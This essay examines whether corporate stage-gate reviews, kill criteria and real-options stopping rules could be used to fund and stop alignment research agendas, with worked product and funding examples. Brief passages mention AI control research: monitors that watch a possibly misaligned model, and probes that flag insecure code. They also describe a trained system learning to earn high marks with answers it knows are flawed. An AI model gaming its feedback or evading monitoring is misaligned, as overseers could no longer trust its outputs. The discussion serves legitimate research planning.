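# Stage-gate reviews and kill criteria: can corporate R&amp;D methods be used to manage alignment research agendas?

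## What is a stage-gate process, and what would it mean to apply one to alignment research?

A stage-gate process is a way of funding a project one stage at a time. Each stage is a bounded period with its own budget and questions to answer. Between stages, the organisation holds a review, called a gate, at which it grants or refuses the money and people for the next stage. Companies use such processes mainly to develop new products. The best-known version is Stage-Gate, the trademarked method of Robert Cooper, a professor emeritus at the business school of McMaster University in Canada.

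Organisations that work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, also have to decide which lines of work to keep funding, but their results are rarely products. Whether the stage-gate method could help them depends on what a gate needs to work, which is easiest to see with an ordinary product.

Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances wants to sell a quiet kettle. Under the typical scheme of Stage-Gate International, the company that Cooper co-founded, the project passes through five stages after the first idea. The first is scoping, which is quick, cheap and mostly desk research into how many kettles people buy and whether a rival already sells a quiet one. In the second, the design stage, the team interviews buyers, checks in the laboratory whether quiet boiling is feasible, and writes a business case. The team then develops the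 kettle and the production line in the third stage, tests both in the plant and in real kitchens in the fourth, and launches the kettle in the fifth. Each stage costs more than the one before, so the company gathers the cheapest information first.

A gate precedes every stage. The first gate screens ideas lightly, while the third, which opens the expensive development stage, is much stricter. The gatekeepers, who make the decisions, must control the resources the project needs next. For the kettle, they might be the heads of engineering, manufacturing, marketing and finance. They read the main results of the last stage, judge them against criteria and choose among four outcomes. "Go" releases the next budget. "Kill" ends the project and frees its engineers. "Hold" pauses it, perhaps because another product needs the laboratory, and "recycle" sends the team back to repeat a stage whose answers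 were inadequate.

Gatekeepers can make this choice by discussion on the day, and a company can hold gates for years this way. They can also commit themselves earlier by writing a kill criterion, a condition under which they will stop the project, before the team does the work. For the kettle, the criterion might be that the project ends at the next gate if no prototype boils a litre of water at under 60 decibels with parts costing less than £15. These figures are imaginary, but a real criterion needs figures of that kind, because a team that has reached 64 decibels will find reasons why 64 is quiet enough. General scorecard headings, such as strategic fit or technical feasibility, apply to every project and leave plenty of room for argument.

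### Where the method came from and how far it has spread

Engineers on large mechanical and chemical projects were approving investment in phases by the 1940s, and in 1958 the American Association of Cost Engineers created four standard types of cost estimate to match those phases. NASA made the practice written policy in October 1965, under the name phased project planning. The policy's four phases were advanced studies, project definition, design, and development with operations.

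NASA had difficulty putting phased planning into practice. According to Levine's *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (1982), the agency already planned in phases, but headquarters wanted more uniform practice and at least one additional point at which top management could intervene. The programme offices accepted the concept but disagreed about the details, so the full guidelines did not appear until August 1968, and line officials then failed to understand or use them. The stated purpose of NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968) was to give management an adequate basis for deciding how far to take a project and what to commit to it, and the document warned against treating its contents as a checklist. Levine also notes that the 1965 directive set no boundary between large projects and supporting research and technology, so the question of which kinds of work belong in a phased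 review dates from about the time such reviews began.

Cooper's version began as a description of what firms with good records in new products were already doing, according to Trott, Baxter and colleagues in *The changing context of innovation management*. Those firms' processes had four to seven stages, and the earliest company example dated from 1964. In *Stage-gate systems*, Cooper (1990) offered the approach to managers as a new tool. Cooper and Kleinschmidt reported results from a handful of companies that had adopted such a process, including IBM, 3M and General Motors, in *New product processes at leading industrial firms*.

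NASA's reviews dealt mainly with engineering and physical design. In Cooper's Stage-Gate version, managers also consider who will buy the product and what return it will bring, from the first idea through to the launch. Within a few years, Cooper (1994), in *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, criticised the existing systems as too slow and bureaucratic, and proposed looser successors with "fuzzy" gates, at which a project can get a conditional go. Later versions also adopted methods from software development. Trott and colleagues object that because Stage-Gate keeps being redefined to match current industry practice, it has few identifiable characteristics left beyond its label.

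That elasticity also makes adoption hard to measure. Stage-Gate International says more than 80 percent of North American companies use some form of the model. The company sells the method, so its figure is worth comparing with published surveys.

A survey that Cooper helped run gives a lower number. *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) reports on 211 businesses that the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC) and Cooper's Product Development Institute surveyed in 2011. Nearly three-quarters had some kind of formal process, and 44.9% said they used it heavily. The respondents came from APQC members with a declared interest in product innovation and from the institute's mailing list, which probably raises the numbers. Cooper's encyclopedia chapter, *The Stage-Gate Product Innovation System*, gives about 75% for US product developers.

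The best evidence for the world outside the United States is a 2021 survey of 651 firms in 37 countries by the Product Development & Management Association (PDMA). *Best practices in new product development and innovation*, by Knudsen, von Zedtwitz and colleagues, reports that 36.8% of the firms used a cross-functional stage-gate process and 21.1% used a functional phase review, a similar method, for a total of 57.9%. Only 6% of the firms were North American, so the survey can't be used to check the company's figure for that continent. Between a third and three-quarters of the firms that answer such surveys probably use gates, depending on what one counts.

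In the same survey, only 10% of the firms with a stage-gate process made mostly software, compared with 18% of the whole sample. Knudsen and colleagues point out that both phase reviews and stage-gate processes were developed for physical goods that contained no software. An alignment group would be applying the method to very different work, and it is disputed whether gates improve results even for physical goods.

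### Alignment and its agendas

Alignment is a research problem because developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out each behaviour by hand. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in situations nobody tested. The feedback can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares this to a student with a less intelligent teacher. The student can learn to write answers that earn high marks while knowing that they are flawed.

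An alignment agenda is a research programme built on one idea about how to deal with this. Mechanistic interpretability rests on the idea that researchers can decode the algorithms inside a trained network, and so check whether a model reaches a harmless-looking answer for the right reasons. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, for instance by giving human judges AI assistants. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be misaligned and look for safeguards that would stop it from causing a catastrophe even if it tried, such as a second model that monitors the first. Strictly speaking, control is an alternative to alignment, but Anthropic lists it among the same research directions, and a manager deciding what to fund would face the same difficulties with it.

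A research agenda may contain dozens of projects and run for years, and the failure of one experiment seldom refutes the idea behind it. When a company develops a kettle, the project and the idea succeed or fail more or less together. Anyone who wants to apply stage gates to alignment research therefore has to say first whether the gates are for projects or agendas.

Three sorts of organisation run alignment research agendas, and their gatekeepers differ. The large AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have their own teams. Nonprofits such as the Alignment Research Center work outside these companies. Governments fund some of the research, in Britain through the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In a company, the gatekeepers would be the managers who allocate researchers and computing power. In a nonprofit that depends on grants,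 the real gatekeepers may be the donors, who control the next stage's money and may never attend a review.

### What a gate would have to judge

Stage-Gate International lists six standard criteria for a gate: strategic fit, product and competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, synergies with what the company does well, and financial reward against risk. Fit, feasibility and synergies still apply in some form to an interpretability agenda. The other three lose most of their meaning, because an account of how a network represents deception has no customers waiting for it and no sales forecast that could give early warning by going wrong. Those three are also the criteria backed by the firmest numbers, which a sceptical finance director can use to overrule an enthusiastic team.

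An alignment research agenda often produces insight deliverables, which are outputs that consist of knowledge rather than a product, such as an explanation of why a model behaves as it does, a theorem about when a method of supervision can be trusted, or a negative result. A kettle that fails its noise test has no value to the company, but a convincing demonstration that a monitoring technique misses dangerous behaviour is valuable because it may keep a developer from relying on the technique. The same finding may also be an excellent reason to stop the agenda. Gatekeepers would therefore have to judge the quality of the last stage's work separately from whether to fund the next stage, although product reviews usually combine the two judgements.

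Timing is another difficulty. The kettle's final test is going on sale, a year or two away. Anthropic's alignment team aims to reduce the risk of catastrophes from future advanced AI systems, and expects the worlds in which its research matters to be radically transformed by the time those systems exist. The team says a central challenge is identifying concrete technical work that researchers can do today to address such risks. The final test of an agenda may therefore require a system that nobody has built, and may come too late to inform any funding decision.

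Researchers work around this with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models, chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. In 2023, Burns and colleagues used one to study the problem of people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. In an experiment on what they call weak-to-strong generalisation, they trained a strong model, GPT-4, on the judgements of a much weaker one, GPT-2, then scored GPT-4 against correct answers they had held back. If the strong model does better than its supervisor, there is some hope of getting good behaviour from imperfect feedback, but the outlook for human supervision is poor if it merely copies its supervisor's mistakes. An experiment like this yields a number, so reviewers can set a threshold for it. But the threshold is useful only to the extent that GPT-2 supervising GPT-4 resembles a person supervising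 a system more capable than any person, and no measurement on the two models can establish that.

Thresholds also become outdated. Anthropic observes that many benchmarks of AI capability, even difficult ones, saturate quickly, which means models soon score so high that the test no longer tracks progress. A criterion that looks demanding when a stage begins may be trivial to meet by the time of the gate, for reasons unrelated to the agenda.

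The mismatch is less severe for some control research, which comes close to product development. A team might build a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to flag moments when the model is writing insecure code. The team could count the cases the probe catches and compare the score with that of a cheaper method. Anthropic warns of a substantial risk that monitors that work on artificial examples will fail on what models actually produce, but the team can name that risk in its criteria. A team trying to understand a network's reasoning in general has much less to count.

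Some firms already adapt the process for research. Cooper and Edgett mention companies that use a shorter, three-stage version for technology development, with more qualitative, nonfinancial criteria for approving projects. Trott and colleagues doubt that such adaptations go far enough. They think highly uncertain projects need the freedom to change fundamental elements, including the underlying concept, and that a process that implies early specification restricts this freedom. Alignment agendas are extremely uncertain, so this disagreement applies to them.

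An organisation that writes criteria for alignment research agendas can stop an agenda that would have succeeded (a false kill) or continue one that will fail (a false pass). It can also write criteria so vague that the researchers themselves end up deciding whether they have met them. The question is whether anyone can write criteria before a stage begins that someone outside the team could check when it ends, and that would separate the agendas worth another stage from the rest.

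## How does a gate review decide between go and kill?

Gatekeepers decide on the evidence that the last stage produced, so the design of a gate begins with the stage before it. Cooper (2026), in *Stage-Gate®*, gives each of his five stages different things to find out. For the quiet kettle, with invented costs, they might look like this:

| Stage | What the team has to find out | What it should have at the end | Cost |
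|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept | Does the idea look attractive and feasible at first sight? | A clearly stated concept | £5,000 |
| 2. Business case | Who would buy exactly what, and would it pay? | A product definition, financial forecasts and a plan | £50,000 |
| 3. Development | Can the engineers make it work? | A working prototype | £300,000 |
| 4. Testing | Does it perform as promised, will buyers accept it, and can the factory make it reliably in volume? | Results from home trials and trial production runs | £400,000 |
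| 5. Launch | Does it sell as forecast? | A product on sale and a post-launch review | £2 million |

The costs rise because the remaining questions get harder to answer through desk research. Two people can look up kettle sales in two weeks, but the company has to run the factory to learn whether it makes good kettles in volume. Cooper compares the process to five-card stud poker, in which the bets grow as the players' information improves. He has also compared it to buying options, as Bergmann and Smolnik note in *Structuring and managing the new product development process*. The company pays a small sum for the right to continue, then uses what it learns to decide whether to pay a larger one.

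Suppose a rival holds a patent on the only heating element that is quiet enough. A patent search in the second stage would reveal this after the company had spent £55,000. If the company skipped the search and learned of the patent from the rival's lawyers at the end of testing, it would have spent about £755,000.

Early information is cheap to gather but unreliable. Cooper and Sommer (2023), in *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development*, point out that the sales estimates in a first business case may be guesses from the sales force. The estimates become more reliable as customers react to prototypes. Gatekeepers therefore reach the strict third gate, which opens development, before they have the evidence they most want.

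### Inside one gate

At the third gate, the kettle team asks for the £300,000 it needs for development and presents the deliverables it agreed to produce: interviews with buyers, laboratory results, a financial forecast and a plan for the next stage. In *Stage-Gate Process*, the US Defense Acquisition University (DAU) tells managers to define a standard menu of deliverables for each gate in advance. Gatekeepers can then send back an incomplete set without arguing about the product's merits.

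In Cooper and Sommer's version, the gatekeepers first check that the team has done the required work and has the main risks under control. If not, the natural outcome is "recycle", which Cooper and Edgett reserve for projects that still look like good investments.

The gatekeepers then turn to the criteria, which Bergmann and Smolnik, following Cooper, divide into must-meet and should-meet. Must-meet questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the product is legal and safe wherever the company sells, or whether it fits the company's strategy at all. A single "no" stops the project. Should-meet questions are matters of degree, such as how much buyers will like the product. The gatekeepers score these answers and add them up, so a strong score on one should-meet question can make up for a weak score on another.

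Cooper and Sommer's scorecard for the later, expensive gates has five factors: strategy, appeal to customers, use of the company's existing strengths, technical feasibility, and reward against risk. These are nearly the same as the six standard criteria for a gate, without market attractiveness. They normally weight the five equally, because a company would have to study its own past projects to work out better weights. But they also set a minimum score for some factors, and a score below it signals a kill, so the minimum works as a must-meet question.

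A factor's importance can also change from gate to gate. *Decision Gate 1*, a University at Buffalo collection of research findings, includes a survey of what firms stress at each review. New-product success was more strongly associated with emphasis on market opportunity at the first screening (0.40) than at the decision to go to market (0.23).

The meeting should take an hour at most. The team presents its project and answers hard questions. Each gatekeeper then scores it alone, so that nobody copies the most senior person, and a facilitator shows everyone the scores. Whoever gave an unusually high or low score has to defend it before the group decides. Cooper and Sommer think this discussion is worth more than the final number. They may be right, but then an outsider who later reads the scorecard can't tell from it why the project went ahead.

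### Three new projects and two places

Suppose the appliance company has enough engineers for two development projects and is already developing a rice cooker. The quiet kettle, a fast toaster and a coffee grinder all reach the third gate in the same week. The gatekeepers score each project from 0 to 10 on each of the five factors, double the total to get a mark out of 100, and require at least 60. The rice cooker has to compete on the same terms to keep its place.

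| Project | Must-meet questions | Strategy | Customers | Strengths | Feasibility | Reward | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | Fails on safety | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 | (84) | Kill |
| Kettle | Passes | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 76 | Go |
| Rice cooker | Passes | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 72 | Go |
| Grinder | Passes | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 66 | Hold |

The toaster would score highest of the four, but its exposed heating element breaks the safety rules in the company's main market, so in practice the gatekeepers would reject it without scoring it. The grinder clears the threshold, so by the company's own standard it is worth developing. But it ranks third among the projects that passed, and the company has room for only two. If the company had had a third team of engineers, the gatekeepers would have approved the grinder on the same evidence.

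The individual scores matter more here than the weights. The grinder would overtake the kettle only if feasibility counted for more than three and a half times as much as each other factor. But the kettle's 6 for feasibility could be the average of three 7s and a 3, with the 3 coming from the head of engineering, who is most likely to know. If she is right, the kettle's total falls only to 70 and it keeps its rank, but a company that requires at least a 4 for feasibility should kill it.

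If the gatekeepers decide "go", they also approve a plan and set the date and deliverables for the next gate. For the kettle, they might grant £300,000 and six engineers for nine months, and ask for a prototype that stays within the kill criterion's limits on noise and cost.

Cooper and Sommer describe how a real company, which they call Clay Products, ranked its projects. It had approved six projects that together needed $2.6 million a quarter, but its budget was $1.5 million, and it was running all six at roughly half the proper staffing. The managers ranked them by scorecard and by a productivity index, which divides a project's expected value by its cost. They funded the top four in full and put the other two on hold.

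One of the two was a drilling fluid with the highest expected value of any project, $5.8 million, but it needed $1 million a quarter. By the company's estimates, the four funded projects were worth $14.1 million together, while the best affordable combination that included the drilling fluid was worth $11.5 million. If those estimates were sound, the managers were right to put it on hold.

That proviso matters because firms that check their old forecasts can find them wrong by a factor of two. Ranking can also favour small projects over ambitious ones. Cooper (2006), in *Winning at new products*, warns that simple, inexpensive projects always win in the short term if all projects compete for the same money. He advises companies to divide the budget by project type first, then rank projects only within each type.

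### Who the gatekeepers are

A gate works badly if the gatekeepers don't control the resources the project needs next. Suppose the kettle's gatekeepers say "go", but the head of manufacturing wasn't in the room and has promised her engineers to someone else. The team then has permission to continue but no staff to do the work. Roughly the same thing had happened six times at Clay Products. When the gatekeepers control the resources, approving one project leaves less for others, which gives them a reason to refuse.

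Gates that commit more money need more senior gatekeepers. In *Optimizing the Stage-Gate Process*, Edgett and Cooper describe a first gate at which a few middle managers meet every month or two to screen ideas. They reject most of them, but they need enough authority to assign two or three people on the spot to an idea they like. The person who proposed a rejected idea gets written feedback on how it fared against each criterion, and the idea goes into a bank where colleagues can read it and suggest improvements. At the later gates of a large project, the gatekeepers are often the business's leadership team.

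In practice, gate reviews are looser than this. In Cooper and Edgett's survey, 70.8% of businesses had clearly designated gatekeepers. In the rest, teams presumably could not always be sure whose approval they needed.

### How reviews become rituals

A company can hold every gate review on schedule and still never stop a project. In about half of the surveyed businesses, gatekeepers often missed or cancelled the meetings. Meetings also tended to end without a decision in about half of the businesses, because they had become project updates. Only 37.3% of respondents said their gatekeepers generally made high-quality contributions.

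Part of the trouble is that most businesses judge a project's success by whether it has kept to its schedule, budget and scope. Cooper and Sommer cite figures putting the share between 71% and 85%. Many firms turn these measures into a traffic-light rating and continue projects rated green. But a kettle project can be on time and within budget after a rival has launched a better kettle at half the price. Cooper and Sommer want gatekeepers to ask whether the project's future value justifies the money still to be spent, and to ignore what the company has already spent. Managers find ignoring past spending hard, especially on projects they approved themselves.

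Cooper says that NASA's phase reviews had a similar limitation, because they assessed a project's readiness but not its continued value. This seems a little unfair to NASA, whose 1968 guidelines were meant to help management decide how far to take a project. The distinction is still useful, because a competent team with a bad project will pass if reviewers ask only whether it has finished its work.

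Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, describe teams that start to see passing the gate as winning. These teams put their effort into slides and rehearsals and spend less time with customers or in the laboratory. Each gate then takes more work, and the gatekeepers learn less from it because they see a polished case for continuing.

Cooper (2008), in *Perspective*, proposed "gates with teeth", with clearly defined gatekeepers, rules for their behavior, and less paperwork. Cooper and Edgett describe how Johnson & Johnson's surgical instruments business, Ethicon Endo-Surgery, cut its gate documents from 90 pages to fewer than five and expected gatekeepers to know the project before the meeting. They also report that 85% of the best-performing businesses in their survey had specific go/kill criteria, compared with a quarter of the worst. But respondents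 rated their own performance, so the survey shows that such criteria are correlated with satisfaction and gives little evidence about which causes the other.

### Conditional gates, lighter tracks and sprints

Cooper and other users of the method have since loosened it in several ways, mostly to make it faster. One is the conditional go, which Cooper and Edgett list as a fifth possible outcome. The gatekeepers approve the project on condition that an event occurs or the team completes an action. For example, the kettle team could start development at once, as long as a supplier confirms the price of the heating element by March. This saves weeks of waiting, but it protects the company only if someone checks in March and has the authority to stop the work.

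Another change is to spare small projects the full process. Many companies run low-risk work, like a new colour for an existing kettle, through three stages with more junior gatekeepers. Cooper and Sommer suggest judging such work by simpler measures, such as how soon the company gets its money back.

The largest change came from Agile software development, in which a team works in short sprints, usually of one to four weeks, and ends each with something that people can test. Companies that make physical products have put sprints inside the stages and kept the gates between them. A team can't build a new kettle every two weeks, but Bergmann and Smolnik explain that a sprint may also end with a finished drawing or a computer simulation. Some companies use longer cycles. Cooper and Sommer describe how Armstrong, an American ceiling manufacturer, developed a seamless acoustic ceiling in six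 rounds of several months each, all of which ended with a working prototype that users tried out.

This changes what gatekeepers approve. Under the original method, the team fixed the definition of the product before development began. In the iterative version, the team may have defined less than half of the product by then, according to Stage-Gate International's *Eight Game-Changing Updates to Modernize Your Stage-Gate® Framework*. Gatekeepers at the third gate therefore can't hold the team to a detailed specification, but they can still hold it to a result, such as the kettle's noise level or the share of test users who would buy it.

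There is little evidence that the hybrid works. Bergmann and Smolnik found only a few studies with positive results for physical products. In the 2021 PDMA survey, Knudsen and colleagues found that 21.9% of the best firms used an agile process, compared with 12.8% of the others. They also found that agile firms made different kinds of product from stage-gate firms, so the process may not explain the difference in performance.

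Sprints also bring back an old problem. At the end of a sprint, the team asks what to do next, and seldom whether to do anything more. Critics quoted by Cooper and Zhao call this a "perpetual-go machine". One remedy is to let bad news call a gate at any time. Cooper and Sommer do this with the productivity index, calculated here as the project's expected value divided by the days of work still needed to finish it:

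productivity index = net present value ÷ person-days remaining

If a project is worth $2 million and needs 200 more person-days, its index is $10,000 per day. The index should rise as the work gets done, because fewer days remain. A rising index therefore doesn't prove that the project is healthy, and managers have to compare it with the forecast they made at the start. In Cooper and Sommer's fictional example, customers are lukewarm about the early prototypes in month seven and some tasks overrun. The expected value falls, the remaining work grows, and the index drops below its forecast, so the managers immediately call a go/no-go meeting.

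### Deciding less and learning faster

In August 2026, Cooper and Xinjin Zhao, a retired ExxonMobil executive, wrote that only 30% of projects approved for development succeed in the market. In their view, decades of better scorecards and financial models have not fixed this because people judge badly under uncertainty. They think companies should rely less on predicting correctly before a decision and more on learning quickly after it. This is a change of emphasis from three years earlier, when Cooper and Sommer cited scorecards that predicted outcomes before development with up to 83% accuracy.

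Cooper and Zhao attribute the 30% figure to the survey by Knudsen and colleagues, but that survey's headline success rate for new products is 59.6%. The two figures probably measure success from different stages. Cooper and Sommer put success at about 60% for products approved for launch and about 25% for projects approved for development. If 30% of approved projects succeed, and so do 60% of launched products, then about half of the approved projects never reach the market. Gatekeepers will have rightly killed some of these at a later gate, but those projects still count as failures in the 30% figure.

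Comparing gatekeepers to a coin flip also can't show whether they choose well, because nobody knows how the projects they rejected would have done.

Even so, a low success rate is a good reason to want cheaper mistakes, which is the aim of Cooper and Zhao's proposal. Gatekeepers would ask, "is there a good reason not to move ahead?" If there isn't, they would give a conditional go and spend the rest of the meeting on the next experiments. Cooper and Zhao say early Stage-Gate systems were biased towards preventing false passes. The new gate would be biased towards preventing false kills, as they believe the gates at many Chinese manufacturers already are. Their account of Chinese practice rests largely on Zhao's observations and conversations, and they don't compare the results of firms that use the two kinds of gate.

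Their argument is strongest where a test is quick and cheap. They expect AI to make more tests quick and cheap by producing virtual prototypes in days instead of months. The argument is weaker for the kettle's production line, which costs the same whether the company learns quickly or slowly. It also assumes that somebody can supply the answer soon after the decision. A kettle maker can ask its customers, but researchers whose decisive test is years away may run many fast experiments without finding out whether they were right to continue.

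When the default is "go", it also matters more to agree in advance on what would be a good reason to stop. Cooper and Zhao want executives to watch a project's value and chances of success on a live dashboard and to call a gate review when the figures turn bad. They looked for such a dashboard for new products and couldn't find one. Until a company builds its own, someone has to write down the figure that would trigger a review and check the project against it.

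## When is stopping a research project the right decision?

Cooper and Sommer advise gatekeepers to ignore past spending, which means it is sometimes right to finish a project that will lose money overall. Suppose the quiet kettle has reached the end of development. The company has spent £355,000 and would need to spend another £2.4 million on testing and launch. If it now expects the kettle to bring in £2.2 million, it should stop, because finishing would lose a further £200,000. If it expects £2.6 million, it should finish. The company should not have started the project, in hindsight, because it will lose £155,000 overall, but stopping now would lose the full £355,000.

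The £355,000 is a sunk cost, because the company can't recover it whatever it does next. Each finished stage also reduces the remaining cost, so a late project needs less promise to justify another stage than a new one does. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, writes of "rational escalation" in the presence of sunk costs. Outsiders therefore can't assume that managers who continue a disappointing project are making a mistake, although psychology and office politics often lead managers to continue too long.

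### Paying for a closer look

When a funder pays for the first stage of a project, it also buys the right to continue. This right is a real option, which *Real options theory* (Sakhartov, 2026) defines as an opportunity to make discretionary later adjustments to an initial investment. The option is worth having if the funder might learn something from the first stage that changes its decision.

Suppose an alignment agenda needs three stages, which cost £1 million, £4 million and £15 million. There is one chance in ten that the idea behind it is sound, in which case the finished work is worth £150 million to the funder. Otherwise it is worth nothing. (Nobody knows how to price an alignment result in pounds, but a funder that prefers one agenda to another is already comparing their values somehow.) If the funder has to commit itself to all three stages at once, the expected value in millions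 is

0.1 × 150 − 20 = −5

and it should decline.

Now add a gate after each of the first two stages, with fallible reviewers. At each gate they pass a sound agenda with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.3. The funder pays for a stage only if the agenda gets that far:

| Stage | Probability that the agenda reaches it | Cost (£ million) | Expected cost (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
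| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.145 | 15 | 2.175 |

The probability that the agenda is sound and also survives both gates is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.064, so the expected payoff is 0.064 × 150 = 9.6. The value of the agenda is now

9.6 − 1 − 1.4 − 2.175 = 5.025

or about +5.

These reviewers aren't especially good. Together, the two gates kill 36% of sound agendas, but they also stop 91% of unsound ones before the £15 million stage. One agenda in ten is sound at the start. That share rises to 23% among agendas that pass the first gate and 44% among those that pass both.

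Most agendas of this kind will end at a gate, after the funder has spent £1 million or £5 million. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin warn against calling such money wasted, because the possibility of stopping early made the first stage worth paying for. They were writing about American proposals for a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal. In their view, the question was whether the technology looked promising enough to study further, and the government could say yes and still reject the crash programme.

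They also calculated an example using data from 1980. Their base case was a $10 billion development programme that could lead to an industry producing a million barrels a day, and that would cut the standard deviation of the estimated cost by $10 a barrel. On those figures, the government should have kept funding the programme as long as it expected coal liquids to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil. So the government could have been right to develop a fuel it expected to be uncompetitive, because its estimate might have been wrong and it would have found out by running the programme.

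### The general rule

The synfuels calculation uses a model from *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981), in which a project has many small stages. The funder pays as it goes, can stop at any point, and benefits only if it completes every stage. At any moment, the funder expects a benefit of μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and expects to pay C to finish. Each stage moves μ up or down and reduces σ.

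Roberts and Weitzman assume that the uncertain benefit follows a normal distribution and that σ shrinks in proportion to C. The funder should then continue as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed quantity with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y across only those cases in which Y is at least μ. It rises when the expected benefit rises, and also when the uncertainty does.

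Weitzman and his co-authors concede that the formula has no simple explanation, but an example shows how it behaves. Suppose finishing a project would cost £10 million. If the funder is certain of the benefit, it should continue only if the benefit is at least £10 million. If the standard deviation of the benefit is £10 million, the cutoff drops to an expected benefit of about £3 million. At a standard deviation of £20 million, the cutoff is about minus £10 million.

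In this model, the cutoff falls below zero once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.25 times the remaining cost. A negative cutoff means funding a project whose result the funder expects to be worse than useless, even before counting the cost. This can make sense because the next few stages might bring very good news, and the funder would stop before completing the project if its expectation proved right.

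Roberts and Weitzman conclude that a funder who can choose the order of the stages should begin with those that yield the most information per pound. In the three-stage agenda, doing the £4 million study before the £1 million one would lower the agenda's value from 5.0 to 3.1, even if the reviews were just as informative. When early tests are cheap and revealing, like wind-tunnel tests on a small model aircraft, the best stopping rule is very lenient at first and stricter later, as in Stage-Gate.

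In theory the funder reviews the project continuously, but it can probably do almost as well with a few reviews. Weitzman and colleagues suspect that three or four stopping points are as good as an infinite number.

Research fits this model imperfectly. Roberts and Weitzman assume that a little work changes the estimate only a little, and say their results don't cover projects with sudden breakthroughs. They also assume that a project stopped before the end yields nothing. But an agenda that produces insight deliverables may leave behind a useful theorem or negative result when it stops, and that possibility makes its early stages more worth funding than the formula implies.

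### What the reviewers' mistakes cost

The funder in this model always knows what the project is currently worth on the evidence so far. Real reviewers may misread that evidence. Suppose the reviewers in the three-stage example pass sound agendas only half the time, while still passing 30% of unsound ones. The two gates now kill three-quarters of the sound agendas, and the value becomes

3.75 − 1 − 1.28 − 1.59 = −0.12

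or about −0.1. The funder should now refuse even the first £1 million, although the budgets, meetings and paperwork may look exactly as they did before.

A gate adds value only through the information its review provides. If the reviewers decided by tossing a coin, the agenda would be worth −3. If they could tell perfectly after the first stage whether the idea was sound, the agenda would be worth 12.1, the most that any arrangement of gates after that stage could achieve. The 5.0 in the original example also depends on the two reviews making independent mistakes. If the second review repeats the first review's test, an agenda that passed once will pass again, and the value falls to 4.4, the same as with one gate.

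In the standard theory of real options, more uncertainty about the future makes an option more valuable. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* (Posen, Leiblein and Chen, 2018) adds uncertainty about what the project is worth now, and biases in how managers learn, to a computational model. In that model, greater uncertainty could reduce the option's value, and committing to one path could be better than staying flexible. An earlier version, *Real Real Options* (2014), suggests that managers seldom use the formal theory because it greatly overstates the value firms can get from flexibility.

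A false kill can also cost far more than a false pass. A false pass at the second gate wastes £15 million, while a false kill there loses the payoff minus the £15 million saved, or £135 million in the example. If the payoff were ten times larger, the false kill would lose £1,485 million, but the false pass would still waste only £15 million.

A funder that expects a larger payoff should therefore make its gates more lenient. The table gives the value of the agenda under four rules, using the original reviewers:

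| Rule | Payoff of £150 million | Payoff of £300 million | Payoff of £1,500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund everything, with no gates | −5.0 | 10.0 | 130.0 |
| Stop if the agenda fails either gate | 5.0 | 14.6 | 91.4 |
| Stop only if it fails the first gate | 4.4 | 16.4 | 112.4 |
| Stop only if it fails both gates | 1.1 | 15.5 | 130.7 |

If a sound agenda is worth £150 million, the funder should stop any agenda that fails either review. If it is worth £300 million, the funder should act on the first review and skip the second, because an agenda that passes the first and would fail the second still has a 7.8% chance of being sound. That chance is worth £23 million, and pursuing the agenda costs £15 million. If a sound agenda is worth £1,500 million, the funder should stop only agendas that fail both reviews. Stopping after either failure would leave it £39 million worse off than having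 no reviews.

Many people who fund alignment research think a successful agenda would be enormously valuable. If they are right, they should tolerate a lot of false passes. But a team can use the same reasoning to get through almost any gate by claiming a large enough payoff, so reviewers need to question the payoff estimate as hard as the chance of success.

The table also assumes that the funder can afford every agenda that passes. If it has only £15 million left, a false pass may leave it unable to fund another agenda that would have succeeded. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) makes a similar point about firms. People inside a project mainly want to avoid a false kill, but the portfolio manager must also consider false passes, which tie up resources that other projects could use better.

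### Projects that can't fail

Adner and Levinthal mainly question the calculations' assumption that a project will stop when it fails its review. Paying in instalments limits the funder's losses only if the funder sometimes refuses to pay the next one. Adner and Levinthal think this refusal is very hard to justify for many projects.

They compare a research project with a financial option, such as the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The option's holder can see the share's market price but can't change it, and the option expires on a known date. A research project has no market price and usually no expiry date, and the team's work changes what the project is worth.

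When the team misses a target, the funder learns only that the team couldn't reach it with the time and money it had. The team might reach it with another year or another method, or the technology might suit a different market. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure" and compare it to Karl Popper's account of science, in which a test can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. The reverse is true of projects, because a team can prove that a project works by completing it, but no test can show that it will never succeed.

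A team can also discover new goals during a project, and these can become the reason for continuing it even though they played no part in the original case. It then becomes hard to tell where one stage ends and the next begins. Adner and Levinthal ask whether a pharmaceutical firm that started a research project on Monday makes a conscious choice on Tuesday to continue. Managers at one high-technology firm told them about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for termination but kept reprieving.

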